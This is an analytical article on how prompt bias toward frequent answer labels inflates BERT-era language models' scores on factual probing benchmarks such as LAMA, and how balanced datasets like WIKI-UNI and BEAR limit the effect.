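$$-\sum_y q'(y)\log b(y) = H(q') + D(q'\,\|\,b),$$

where $H(q')$ is the entropy of the tuning answers, which no prompt can change. The search can therefore improve its result by moving the prompt bias $b$ towards $q'$, until the two match. At that point the most common tuning label is also the model's favoured label. Since the test counts only the top answer, the model then gives that label to every question. In practice the subject does have some influence, and a search can also improve by bringing out real knowledge. Nothing in the objective separates the two kinds of improvement.

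Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this by discarding prompts that contain proper nouns or any of the correct answers. Zhong and colleagues nonetheless found six relations in which AutoPrompt's prompt makes BERT-base give the majority label more than 95% of the time:

| Relation | Words between subject and blank | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| genre | freaking genre orchestra fiction acid | jazz |
| position played | played colors skier ↔ defensive | midfielder |
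| occupation | supporters studied politicians musician turned | politician |
| instrument | playingdrum concertoative electric | piano |
| position held | explorers voting municipal → consecrated | bishop |
| employer | 1987adeNBC computing succeeded | IBM |

The prompt with "explorers voting municipal" produces "bishop" for every subject in the relation. Zhong and colleagues write that it is often unclear why such prompts work. In most of these cases, though, the last word before the blank forms a familiar phrase with the answer: acid jazz, defensive midfielder, musician turned politician, electric piano. A filter that bans the answer still allows words that usually come just before it.

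Much smaller changes can have a similar effect. With LAMA's manual prompt for the relation "position held", "[X] has the position of [Y]", BERT-base answers "bishop" 9.5% of the time. LPAQA's prompt adds one word, "[X] has the position of a [Y]", and "bishop" rises to 50.9% of the answers, although it is correct for only 27.3% of the subjects. If the model gave that many "bishop" answers to subjects chosen at random, they would be right for about 14% of all subjects. The model scores 16.1% on the relation with LPAQA's prompt, so random "bishop" answers could account for most of its score.

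Wang and colleagues tested whether skewed tuning data causes the bias by retraining P-tuning after cutting the two most common labels of each relation down to the frequency of the third. Entropy rose from 1.75 to 1.92, so the skew had caused some of the bias. Entropy stayed below the 2.08 of the manual prompts, perhaps because the trimmed data was still uneven. Accuracy fell slightly, from 49.4% to 48.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having less data to tune on, but fewer lucky guesses would also lower accuracy.

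### Prompts for a network that has learned nothing

Shin and colleagues presented prompting as safer than the usual alternative, training a small classifier on a model's internal states. Such a classifier can learn the task itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model had the information. A prompt adds no parameters to the model, so they regarded a model's score on a prompted test as a lower bound on what it knows.

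Zhong and colleagues checked whether a prompt can learn the task too. They built a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, so any correct answer had to come from the facts used to tune the prompt. With OptiPrompt, the network still got 19.9% right on a reduced version of LAMA whose answers are single tokens in all of the models they compared. On the full benchmark, their results for the individual relations average about 17%, and the majority label accounts for about 16 of those points. In the continent relation, for example, the random network was right 72.3% of the time because it always answered "Antarctica".

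This is possible because the tuned vectors affect the output at the blank even though they pass through random layers. Gradient descent can adjust them until the output favours the desired token. Picking one token out of 21,000 takes only about 14 bits, and 3,840 adjustable numbers can hold far more than that. In a few relations, OptiPrompt gave more than one answer. For languages spoken, it got 25.3% right by answering sometimes English and sometimes French, and the majority label accounts for only 7.3 points of this.

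AutoPrompt scored 0% with the random network, but this shows only that its search failed under those conditions. AutoPrompt can only use existing words, and in a random network "consecrated" has no connection with "bishop". In the trained BERT the two words are connected, and there the same method found the six prompts in the table above. Zhong and colleagues also ran an intermediate test, in which they randomised only the vectors that represent the input words and kept the rest of BERT as trained. AutoPrompt then scored 57.5% on the continent relation, and all of its correct answers were the majority label. Success in these tests proves that a method can pass on answers from its tuning data, but a method that fails them may still be able to do so.

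Subtracting 20 points from OptiPrompt's score could underestimate what BERT knows, because BERT may really know some of the facts that the random network got right. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They labelled a fact easy if it could be predicted by the naive Bayes classifier or by a BERT that they had partly or fully randomised and then trained on the tuning facts. All other facts were hard.

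| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt (starting from the manual prompt) | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Almost all of AutoPrompt's advantage over the manual prompts is on the easy facts. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on the hard ones, which suggests that it also brings out information the manual prompts miss. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may still be predictable from the tuning data in ways they did not detect with their three models.

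### Do better prompts just fit LAMA better?

Cao and colleagues argue that prompts score well on LAMA because their bias resembles LAMA's answers. They calculated the KL divergence between each kind of prompt's bias and the benchmark's answer distribution, and compared it with BERT-large's score:

| Prompts | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.27 | 30.36% |
| Mined (LPAQA) | 10.40 | 39.49% |
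| AutoPrompt | 10.27 | 40.36% |

The kinds of prompt with smaller divergence had higher scores. But there are only three kinds, and their scores would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Two of the three also have nearly the same divergence and score.

Cao and colleagues give more striking examples from single relations, but they chose these because the improvements were large, so the examples don't show what is typical. For work location, the manual prompt "[X] used to work in [Y]" has a divergence of 19.07 and scores 11.01%. Although the mined prompt "[X] was born in [Y]" isn't about work, it has a divergence of 2.21 and scores 40.25%. In another relation, between a subject and the kind of thing it is, changing "[X] is a [Y]" to "[X] is a small [Y]" reduces the divergence from 22.98 to 13.98 and raises the score from 30.15% to 52.60%.

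A prompt can also have a low divergence simply because it leads the model to give the right type of answer. The test did not restrict answers to one type, so "used to work in" could lead to "advertising" as well as "London". In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues put ten example facts before each question, none of which had the correct answer as its object. For work location, the share of answers that were cities rose by about 71 percentage points, so at most 30% can have been cities before. The score rose by 26 points, to about 37%, close to what "was born in" achieved. Much of the advantage of "was born in" may therefore come from making the model name a city at all.

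KL divergence is large whenever a prompt gives very little probability to the words that are often correct, so it doesn't distinguish this effect from a match with LAMA's most common cities. A typed test separates the two better because it ignores words of the wrong kind.

### Label priors in newer models

Later studies look for the same kind of preference in models that follow instructions. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting the letters in a sequence. The sequence lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 100. The model did well when the length was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, but it scored 0% on most other lengths and never gave most of the numbers as an answer. In another task, it had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back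 one place in the alphabet. It worked out all seven letters of "infidel" correctly but then wrote "infield".

Zhang and colleagues measured the model's label prior on the decoding task with a prompt-only query, in which they told it to guess the answer before they showed it the encoded text. They recorded how strongly it favoured each candidate word, then compared this ranking, layer by layer, with the model's ranking when it had the text. In most layers, the two rankings correlated either on nearly all questions or on almost none. The prior therefore seems to affect the answer at particular stages of the computation.

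A single prompt-only query may reflect quirks of the token that replaces the subject. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, reduce this risk by using many uninformative inputs. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked by how many places, from 0 to 25, someone had shifted the alphabet to produce them. No answer is better than any other. For each input $i$, they compared the probability $p_i(y)$ of every answer with that of a fixed reference answer $y_0$. With $m$ inputs, their estimate of the preference for $y$ works out as

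$$\hat{a}(y) = \frac{1}{m + \tau\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_i(y)}{p_i(y_0)}.$$

The estimate is nearly a plain average. The term $\tau\sigma^2$, which depends on how much noise is assumed and how strongly an even spread is expected, pulls it slightly towards no preference.

All three models had clear but different preferences. The two Gemma models favoured small shifts, and the larger one put much of its probability on a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may come from the traditional Caesar cipher, which moves each letter by three places. Llama's preferences were more spread out and gave more weight to large shifts. These models have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show how strong such preferences are in the leading models of 2026.

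An average over inputs still depends on the instructions around them. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examined which topics models write about when the prompt does not specify one. The mix of topics was nearly the same in random halves of the outputs from one style of prompt, but it differed between styles. If answer labels behave the same way, a label prior measured with one wording may not hold for another.

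## How much the favoured answer earned on LAMA

Xu and colleagues measured how well BERT-base would score if it always gave the answer a prompt favours. For each of LAMA's 41 relations, they ran the prompt-only query and counted the favoured label as the answer to every question in the relation. They did this with all four kinds of prompt, and also on LAMA-UHN and WIKI-UNI, a dataset that Cao and colleagues built so that every label of a relation is correct equally often. The table shows these scores next to BERT-base's ordinary accuracy with the same prompts, all averaged over relations.

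| Prompts | LAMA, favoured label | LAMA, BERT-base | LAMA-UHN, favoured label | LAMA-UHN, BERT-base | WIKI-UNI, favoured label | WIKI-UNI, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.23% | 37.1% | 4.87% | 27.3% | 1.05% | 20.0% |
| LPAQA | 6.36% | 38.1% | 5.89% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 19.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.52% | 43.9% | 13.16% | 33.4% | 1.71% | 20.6% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.47% | 49.4% | 17.55% | 39.5% | 1.72% | 23.1% |

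On LAMA, always giving the favoured label scores about a seventh as much as BERT-base with manual prompts and a third as much with OptiPrompt. On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out questions whose answers the subject's name gives away, OptiPrompt's favoured labels score slightly higher than on LAMA, while BERT-base scores ten points lower, so the favoured labels score 44% as much as the model. On WIKI-UNI, always giving the favoured label scores below 2% with every kind of prompt.

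Always giving the favoured answer scores higher than sampling from the prompt bias, and it also better matches how BERT answers in these tests. BERT's answer is always its top-ranked label, so if its ranking didn't depend on the subject, it would give the favoured label every time.

Another of their experiments suggests that the averages don't come from just a few small relations. They deleted every question whose correct answer was the prompt's favoured label, which removed 5,852 of LAMA's 34,017 questions (17.2%) with OptiPrompt and 1,445 (4.2%) with manual prompts. These percentages, which pool all the questions, are close to the averages. Deleting the four labels that each prompt favoured most removed 33% of the questions with OptiPrompt and 20% with manual prompts. With OptiPrompt, a model that used the subject only to choose among four favourites could therefore answer up to a third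 of the benchmark correctly, which the constant-answer score doesn't show.

### How close the prompts come to the ceiling

No set of constant answers can score more than about 22% on LAMA, and always giving the labels OptiPrompt favours scores three quarters of that. The comparison is slightly inexact because the 22% comes from papers that filtered the data differently. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, counted 34,039 facts.

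Zhong and colleagues scored 17.3% by always giving the most common label in the tuning data, which is a more useful comparison. OptiPrompt's vectors were fitted to the same data, and its favoured labels score almost as high, at 16.47%. AutoPrompt also used this data but scores lower, perhaps because its search sometimes misses the most common label. In the record label relation, the most common tuning label is correct for 37.5% of the questions, but AutoPrompt scored 4.2% in Zhong and colleagues' test.

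The 16.47% also comes from one particular set of prompts. Xu and colleagues trained their own OptiPrompt vectors with 50 passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.03, whereas Zhong and colleagues used 10 passes and a rate of 0.003. Longer or faster training could easily make the bias stronger, but neither paper tests this.

The favoured label's score limits how much of the model's accuracy it can explain. OptiPrompt's favoured labels are correct for 16.47% of the questions, so even if BERT-base got all of those right, at least 32.9 points of its 49.4% accuracy came from questions with other answers. The same subtraction leaves 31.9 points for manual prompts, 31.7 for LPAQA and 30.4 for AutoPrompt. These remainders are so similar that the favoured labels could account for nearly all of the tuned prompts' advantage over manual ones. This is uncertain, because the subtraction assumes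 that the model answered every favoured-label question correctly, and with manual prompts it may well have missed many of them.

Common labels also contributed a large part of LPAQA's improvement on LAMA, judging by balanced accuracy, which counts every label equally. Jiang and colleagues found that their best single prompts raised BERT-base's ordinary accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, but its balanced accuracy was 22.8% both before and after. BERT-large's ordinary accuracy rose from 32.3% to 39.4%, while its balanced accuracy rose much less, from 25.7% to 28.1%.

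### Religion, positions and continents

Scores for individual relations show more clearly where the gains come from. The scores below are from Zhong and colleagues' untyped test of BERT-base, in which OptiPrompt started from the manual prompts. The last column gives the share of LAMA questions for which the most common tuning label is correct.

| Relation | Manual | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Most common tuning label |
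|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| religion | 0.6% | 59.8% | 60.5% | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| position played | 0.5% | 23.7% | 41.7% | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| continent | 25.4% | 16.9% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| citizenship | 0.0% | 41.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| administrative area | 23.3% | 22.8% | 28.9% | 41.4% | 0.6% |

On position played, AutoPrompt's score equals the majority label's share of the correct answers. On religion, AutoPrompt scores 6.8 points above that share and OptiPrompt 22.8 points above it. But we can't tell from a score above the share how many of the questions the model got right had the majority label as their answer.

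Zhong and colleagues' split into easy and hard facts makes it possible to count both. In the first three relations, the number of easy facts equals the number of questions with the majority label, and their control models had got all of those right by always giving that label. The easy facts there must therefore be exactly the majority-label questions. Converting the percentages back into questions gives the following:

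| Relation | Prompts | Correct where the majority label is the answer | Correct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| religion | Manual | 0 of 254 | 3 of 219 |
| | LPAQA | 205 | 78 |
| | AutoPrompt | 254 | 32 |
| | OptiPrompt | 246 | 116 |
| position played | Manual | 5 of 397 | 0 of 555 |
| | LPAQA | 225 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 397 | 0 |
| | OptiPrompt | 395 | 24 |
| continent | Manual | 240 of 705 | 8 of 270 |
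| | LPAQA | 135 | 30 |
| | AutoPrompt | 691 | 75 |
| | OptiPrompt | 704 | 137 |

For position played, always answering "midfielder" could explain almost all the correct answers. AutoPrompt got every midfielder right and no other players. LPAQA's result is stranger, because its prompt only changes the manual prompt's "plays in" to "plays at". Jiang and colleagues report that this change raised the score by 23.2 points. BERT-base then answered 226 questions correctly, 225 of them about midfielders. OptiPrompt added only 24 correct answers for players in other positions.

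The results for religion are more mixed. AutoPrompt scores slightly higher than LPAQA overall, but it looks like the worse choice for finding out what BERT knows, because it got only 32 questions right whose answer was not the majority label, compared with 78 for LPAQA. OptiPrompt got 359 more questions right than the manual prompt, and 113 of these had an answer other than the majority label. A constant answer could therefore explain at most about two thirds of its gain.

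The manual prompt scored only 0.6% on religion, perhaps partly because of its grammar, and this low baseline also makes every alternative look good. Jiang and colleagues gained 60.0 points over it with "[X] who converted to [Y]", a phrase that a noun completes naturally. Since the manual prompt got none of the 254 majority-label questions right, the label it favours, "Christian", is probably not the majority label. The prompt would then be an example of a strong bias that adds little to the score.

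A constant answer explains little in the last two relations. The most common country is correct for only a tenth of the citizenship questions, so at least 37 of OptiPrompt's 47.1 points come from other countries. Much of that gain may come from wording that leads the model to name a country at all. For the administrative area where a place lies, OptiPrompt answered about 160 more questions than the manual prompt, and about 126 of them were hard facts, which none of the control models had predicted. Here too, the prompt may partly help the model give the right kind of place.

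On place of birth, OptiPrompt scores 20.6%, slightly below the manual prompt's 21.1%, although always answering with the most common city in the tuning data would be correct for about 6% of the questions. Most of OptiPrompt's largest gains are in relations where a few answers dominate or where the manual prompt was poorly worded.

### Does prompt bias inflate accuracy by 16.47 points?

The experiment doesn't support the claim in Xu and colleagues' introduction that OptiPrompt's bias "helps inflate absolute accuracy by over 16.47%" on LAMA. The 16.47% is the accuracy of the favoured labels without any information about the subject, and BERT-base may be able to answer some of the same questions correctly without the bias. If it can already answer that someone was born in Paris, a preference for Paris adds nothing to its score on that question.

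Suppose three models answer 100 questions about birthplaces, and Paris is the correct answer to 16 of them. All three favour Paris, so always giving that answer would score 16% for each model.

| Model | Facts it knows | Gained through the preference | Lost through the preference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 34 | 16 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 44 | 10 | 4 | 50% |

Model A knows all 16 of the people born in Paris. Model B knows none of them and answers "Paris" whenever it has no better idea. Model C gains 10 correct answers by luck but loses four by answering "Paris" for people whose birthplaces it knows. The preference for "Paris" inflates their scores by 0, 16 and 6 points respectively, but neither ordinary accuracy nor the constant-answer score distinguishes the three models.

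A true measure of inflation would compare the same model on the same questions with and without the preference:

$$\text{inflation} = \text{accuracy with the preference} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

This equals the share of questions that the model gets right only because of the preference, minus the share that it gets wrong only because of it. In one such error, BERT-base calls Vladislav Tretiak a midfielder when given LAMA's manual prompt and restricted to positions as answers. Tretiak was an ice hockey goaltender, and the sport has no midfielders.

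The 16.47 figure isn't a strict upper limit either, because a preference for a second or third label can also turn wrong answers into right ones, and the constant-answer score leaves those out. The true inflation could therefore be larger or smaller, or even negative if the preference loses more correct answers than it gains. When Xu and colleagues tried to subtract the preference from BERT's output, OptiPrompt's score on LAMA fell by 15.6 points. This is much closer to the comparison above, provided the subtraction removes only the preference. Their figure may therefore be about right for OptiPrompt, but the constant-answer experiment doesn't establish it.

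The religion relation shows how much the two quantities can differ. On the 219 questions where the majority label was wrong, OptiPrompt got 116 right, so it gave that label at most 103 times, or 47%. Where the label was correct, OptiPrompt gave it 97% of the time. Peirce's measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is therefore at least 0.50, compared with zero for a constant answer. The subject clearly influenced the answers, though some of that influence could have come from clues in the name. AutoPrompt's results on players' positions show no such influence, because it got every midfielder right and everybody else wrong.

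Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, came closer to measuring the overlap by starting from correct answers. They took 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, had completed correctly. They replaced each subject with a word such as "He", "She" or "It" and checked whether the model's original answer was among its ten most probable words for the new sentence. The original answer was in the top ten for 355 of the facts (29%), including 20 for which the person's name also pointed to the answer.

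This still counts answers that the prompt might have supplied, and the model may have known some of these facts anyway. An answer need only be among ten likely words, which is a much looser condition than being the favoured label. Saynova and colleagues say that their filters show only that such a shortcut is possible. The filters also miss some cases, which lowers the count. However, the check covers only questions that the model answered correctly, whereas the constant-answer score also includes questions that it got wrong.

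The number 16.47 appears in two papers by coincidence. In Xu and colleagues' paper, it is the score BERT-base's favoured labels earn on LAMA with OptiPrompt. In Cao and colleagues' paper, it is BERT-large's ordinary accuracy on WIKI-UNI with manual prompts.

### No repeat on current models

The 16.47% score is for a model from 2018, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the constant-answer test on newer models. Xu and colleagues included Llama 2 7B, which scored 51.9% on LAMA with manual prompts, but they tested only the effect of correcting for the bias and did not report what the model would score by always giving its favoured labels. Saynova and colleagues also tested nothing newer than Llama 2.

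If always giving the favoured answer would earn 16%, that would matter less for a model that gets nearly everything right. A model that scored 95% would get at least 79 of its 95 points from questions with other answers. BERT-base with OptiPrompt got at least 33 of its 49 points from such questions.

Prompts can still bias newer models towards particular answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared how often models chose each of the options A to E with how often each was correct. The models tended to choose whichever letter the instructions had used to illustrate the answer format, and the order in which the instructions listed the letters could also affect the choice. The researchers therefore left the letters out of the instructions and restricted the models' output to valid answers. They describe these findings as initial, and the tendency to choose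 one letter doesn't by itself show how many marks the models gained from it.

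## Why evenly spread answers resist the strategy, and what they still let through

Suppose a relation has $k$ labels and each is the correct answer to $n$ questions, for $kn$ questions in all. A model that always gives the same label gets $n$ of them right, so it scores $n/(kn) = 1/k$. If the repeated word isn't one of the labels, the model scores zero. With 50 equally common birthplaces, a constant answer scores 2%, whichever of those cities the prompt favours.

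Drawing answers at random from the prompt bias doesn't help either. The expected score is again $1/k$, or less if some of the answers aren't labels.

Real models do take some notice of the subject, so a second bound is more useful. However often a model gives a label, that label is correct for only $n$ questions and can add at most $1/k$ to the score. If the label makes up a share $p(y)$ of the model's answers, the surplus over $1/k$ must be wrong. Over all labels,

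$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_y \min\left(p(y), \tfrac{1}{k}\right).$$

On WIKI-UNI, the evenly spread dataset of Cao and colleagues, the surplus can be large, as their counts for BERT-large with LAMA's manual prompts show. All figures are averages over relations:

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the most common correct answer | 22.04% | 1.68% |
| Questions to which the model gives its most common answer | 31.09% | 27.12% |
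| Questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Questions to which the model gives its five most common answers | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| Score | 30.36% | 16.47% |

On LAMA, the model's most common answer could be right for up to 22 of every 100 questions. On WIKI-UNI, the model gives its most common answer 27 times per 100 questions, but that answer can be right for fewer than two of them, so at least 25 of those uses are mistakes. Together, the five most common answers must be wrong on at least 44% of the questions.

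BERT-large kept giving much the same answers even though the correct ones had changed. For each of three kinds of prompt, its answer frequencies on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.8 in more than half of the relations.

### Cutting every answer down to the median

To build WIKI-UNI, Cao and colleagues kept LAMA's 41 relations but took new facts from Wikidata. For each relation they sampled 50,000 facts with single-token answers and dropped those whose answer was missing from the models' vocabulary. They then grouped the facts by answer, randomly sampled the larger groups down to the median group size, and deleted groups smaller than the median.

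A relation with five birthplaces would change like this:

| Answer | Facts before | Facts after |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 100 | 20 |
| London | 40 | 20 |
| Rome | 20 | 20 |
| Vienna | 10 | 0 |
| Florence | 5 | 0 |

Before the cut, always answering "Paris" scores 100 out of 175, or 57%. Afterwards it scores 20 out of 60, or 33%. Always answering "London" or "Rome" scores the same, and "Vienna" now scores nothing.

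In Xu and colleagues' constant-answer scores, the labels favoured by manual prompts did worse on WIKI-UNI than those favoured by the other three kinds of prompt. A constant answer earns either $1/k$ or nothing in a balanced relation with $k$ distinct answers, so the manual prompts must be losing points by favouring labels that WIKI-UNI doesn't contain.

The median rule also makes the relations very unequal in size. If 50,000 facts share a handful of answers, as they would for continents, the median answer may have thousands of facts. If most answers occur only once, the median is one, and each answer keeps a single fact. Wiland and colleagues criticise WIKI-UNI for this imbalance, noting that seven of its 41 relations account for more than half of the questions.

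The criticism matters less when the score is an average over relations, as in both of these studies, than when all the questions are pooled. OptiPrompt's favoured labels score 1.72% as an average over relations, but the dataset sizes that Xu and colleagues list imply that these labels are correct for 2,847 of the 62,995 pooled questions, or 4.5%. The large relations evidently tend to have few labels, and a constant answer scores highest on relations like these.

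### How much of BERT's fall comes from the balance

BERT-large's score falls by 13.9 points between LAMA and WIKI-UNI, and RoBERTa-large's by 10.1, from 23.65% to 13.59%. Cao and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations of such models' factual knowledge are unreliable. They may be right, but the two datasets differ in more than their answer distributions.

Each of LAMA's facts has a matching Wikipedia sentence, and BERT's training text included Wikipedia. WIKI-UNI's facts come from Wikidata, so they may not have appeared in that training text. BERT could therefore do worse on WIKI-UNI even if it favoured no label.

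Balanced accuracy can roughly separate the two effects, because it gives every label equal weight but keeps LAMA's facts. In Jiang and colleagues' results for manual prompts, BERT-large's balanced accuracy is 6.6 points below its ordinary accuracy, which is about half of the drop from LAMA to WIKI-UNI. The rest may well come from the different facts. This split is only an estimate, because balanced accuracy includes LAMA's rarest answers, while the median rule removes rare answers from WIKI-UNI.

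When Xu and colleagues corrected BERT-base's output for the prompt's preference, the manual prompts still scored higher on LAMA (32.4%) than on WIKI-UNI (24.2%), which supports the same conclusion.

### A different favourite for each kind of subject

An even spread of answers doesn't remove all the benefit of favouring a label. Xu and colleagues took the 32 labels that each manual prompt favoured most and deleted every WIKI-UNI question with one of these answers. BERT-base's accuracy fell from 20.0% to 14.5%. About 63% of the questions remained, so the model must have got roughly 29% of the deleted ones right, twice its success rate on the others. (This treats the scores as if they were pooled, so it is approximate.)

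A model can produce such a difference by giving some labels too often. Suppose BERT answers "London" to a third of all birthplace questions. Most of those answers are wrong, but the questions about the few people born in London are very likely to be among that third. BERT then gets nearly all the Londoners right, whether or not it has learned anything about them, and nearly all its mistakes are about people born elsewhere.

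Blind guessing can't score more than $1/k$ on average, even if the model spreads its guesses over many favourites. To score higher, the model needs some information about the subject, but a little is enough. Suppose the answers to a set of birthplace questions are 60 equally common cities, six in each of ten countries. A model that can tell which country a person comes from, perhaps only from the name, could always give its favourite city in that country. It would be right about everyone born in those ten favourite cities and score 10/60, or 16.7%, compared with 1.7% for a constant answer. If a tester removed the questions whose answers are those ten cities, its score would drop to zero.

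When each of $k$ labels is the correct answer equally often, a model that uses only $m$ of them can score up to $m/k$. Balance limits each label's contribution to the score to $1/k$, but it doesn't limit how many labels can contribute.

The drop from 20.0% to 14.5% may have other causes. BERT may actually know more about people born in London than about people born in smaller places, since its training text probably mentions them more. Deleting 32 labels also removes some relations entirely, such as the continent relation, because there are fewer than 32 continents. The average then covers a different mix of relations.

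Xu and colleagues found that accuracy after their correction hardly changed as they deleted more labels, from about 24% on all the questions to between 22% and 23% on those that remained. If the ordinary score fell only because the remaining questions were harder, the corrected score should have fallen about as much. This supports their view that prompt bias inflates scores on WIKI-UNI too, but doesn't prove it. The correction makes the model less likely to give its favoured labels, which are always wrong on the remaining questions, so it should do relatively well on them anyway.

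### BEAR

BEAR, the benchmark that Wiland and colleagues introduced in 2024, balances the answers within each relation and the sizes of most relations. Its 7,731 questions cover 60 relations. In 46 of these, several subjects share each answer, and each relation has 5 to 25 possible answers and about 150 questions. The other 14 relations are one-to-one, each with 60 questions and 60 answers, and each answer is correct once.

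A model that picks candidate answers at random scores 4.7% on BEAR. Because the answers are evenly spread, always giving the same answer within each relation earns the same score. The baseline is 1.7% on the one-to-one relations and 5.1% on the others. The 5.1% is higher than an average of about 23 answers per relation would suggest, because a few relations with short answer lists raise it. A constant answer earns 20% in a relation with five answers and 4% in one with 25.

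BERT-base scores 37.1% in the typed test on LAMA and 18.4% on BEAR. The best constant answers would score about 22% on LAMA but only 4.7% on BEAR. BERT-base beats them by about 15 points on LAMA and 14 on BEAR, so much of the difference between its two scores could come from the higher score that constant answers get on LAMA.

The model's answer is the candidate whose complete sentence gets the highest score. For models that read from left to right, the score of a sentence $x$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

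$$\log P(x) = \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

For a masked model such as BERT, which doesn't produce this sum directly, the program hides each token in turn, along with any later tokens of the same word, and adds up the log-probability the model gives each token. Answers can therefore have any number of tokens, unlike in LAMA.

Ranking whole sentences doesn't remove a model's preference for some labels. A sentence that ends in a common name can be more probable than one that ends in a rare name, whatever its subject. The even spread of answers limits how much this preference can raise the model's score.

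Every relation also has three templates, so that a score doesn't depend on one wording. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when "The capital of [X] is [Y]" was changed to "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", while Llama 2's didn't fall.

Wiland and colleagues compared BEAR with LAMA on the relations that the two share, using the same templates and sentence-ranking method. Models scored lower on BEAR. The researchers attribute this to the balanced answers and to the removal of subjects whose names reveal the answer. They had also favoured better-known subjects, preferring those with Wikipedia pages in many languages and excluding those whose pages had fewer than 10,000 views over several years. That should have made BEAR easier, which strengthens their explanation.

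A balanced test can also show which labels a model gives too often. In *LM-Pub-Quiz*, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024) converted the sentence scores for the continent relation into probabilities and averaged them over all the subjects. A model with perfect knowledge would give every continent the same average. RoBERTa-base favoured South America and Antarctica, while GPT-2 and Mistral 7B favoured Europe.

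Mistral's distribution was much closer to even, but the model also placed 98% of the subjects on the right continent, compared with 62% for GPT-2 and 45% for RoBERTa-base. Because the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that is nearly always right has to give each continent about equally often. Mistral may therefore still favour one continent, even though that preference seldom decides its answer here.

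### Scores on BEAR since 2024

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* extended BEAR to five templates per relation and tested newer models. The Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 models below are all versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Accuracy on BEAR |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.0% |
| ModernBERT-large | 22.0% |
| BERT-base | 18.1% |

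Newer models don't necessarily do better. Gemma 3 12B scores below the older and smaller Gemma 7B, and every model in the table scores below the 66.9% that Llama 2 13B reached with three templates. Training on instructions may have made sentence probabilities a worse guide to a model's answers in conversation, though the study doesn't test this.

None of these models is close to the best systems of 2026. Nobody appears to have published BEAR scores for those systems, perhaps because the test needs the probability of every token in a given sentence, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

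The number of candidates has a large effect even when every answer is equally common. On BEAR's one-to-one relations, GPT-2 large scored 20.1% with all 60 candidates but 49% when *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* offered only five per question. Guessing explains part of this, since it earns 1.7% with 60 candidates and 20% with five. One can subtract it by rescaling the scores so that a guesser gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

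$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

On a balanced test, the score corrected for guessing is Cohen's kappa. GPT-2 large still scores much higher with five candidates (0.36) than with 60 (0.19). With fewer wrong answers on the list, even weak information about the subject is often enough to put the right answer first. Balanced tests with lists of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, even after this correction.

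To compare BEAR scores with training text, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted how many sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer of each fact. They then fitted a curve relating this count to the chance of a correct answer. For facts with no matching sentence, the curve gives a chance of about 12%.

That is well above BEAR's baseline of 4.7%. The researchers suggest that their simple matching missed some statements of the facts, and that the models could make educated guesses from related facts. The baseline isn't an exact limit either, because the facts without a match are only part of BEAR, and their answers may not be evenly spread.

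A stricter check is to train a second model without the relevant sentences. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) does this with BEAR to study which training examples influence a model's answers. It counts a fact as learned from a set of sentences only if a model trained with them ranks the right answer first and a model trained without them does not. If the first model ranks the right answer first only because the prompt favours it, the second model will probably do the same, and the fact doesn't count. The paper still calls this criterion loose, and training extra models for each set of facts takes far more computing than balancing a dataset.

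Some newer knowledge tests balance features other than labels. In SimpleQA, a 2024 collection of short factual questions, 32.8% of questions ask for a date and 24.1% for a person's name. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed questions to even out the types of answer and, as a secondary aim, the topics. This was meant to avoid penalising a model too heavily for one weakness, such as handling dates. A constant answer should earn very little on either version, because there are so many possible dates and names. But balancing types does little against constant answers if one answer dominates within a type.

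### What balancing costs

In the birthplace example, balancing deleted 115 of 175 facts and removed Vienna and Florence entirely, so the test can't show whether a model knows who was born in either city. Balancing also removed whole relations from BEAR. Wiland and colleagues began with 234 relations and rejected some because they had too few answers with enough facts. They later dropped another 18, reducing the benchmark from 78 relations to 60, because they could find no workable balance for them. The remaining relations are the ones that were easy to balance, and they may not be typical of what people ask about.

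Balancing the answers doesn't help much when there are few possible answers. Always giving the same answer still scores 20% on a balanced test with five labels, and 50% on a balanced yes/no test.

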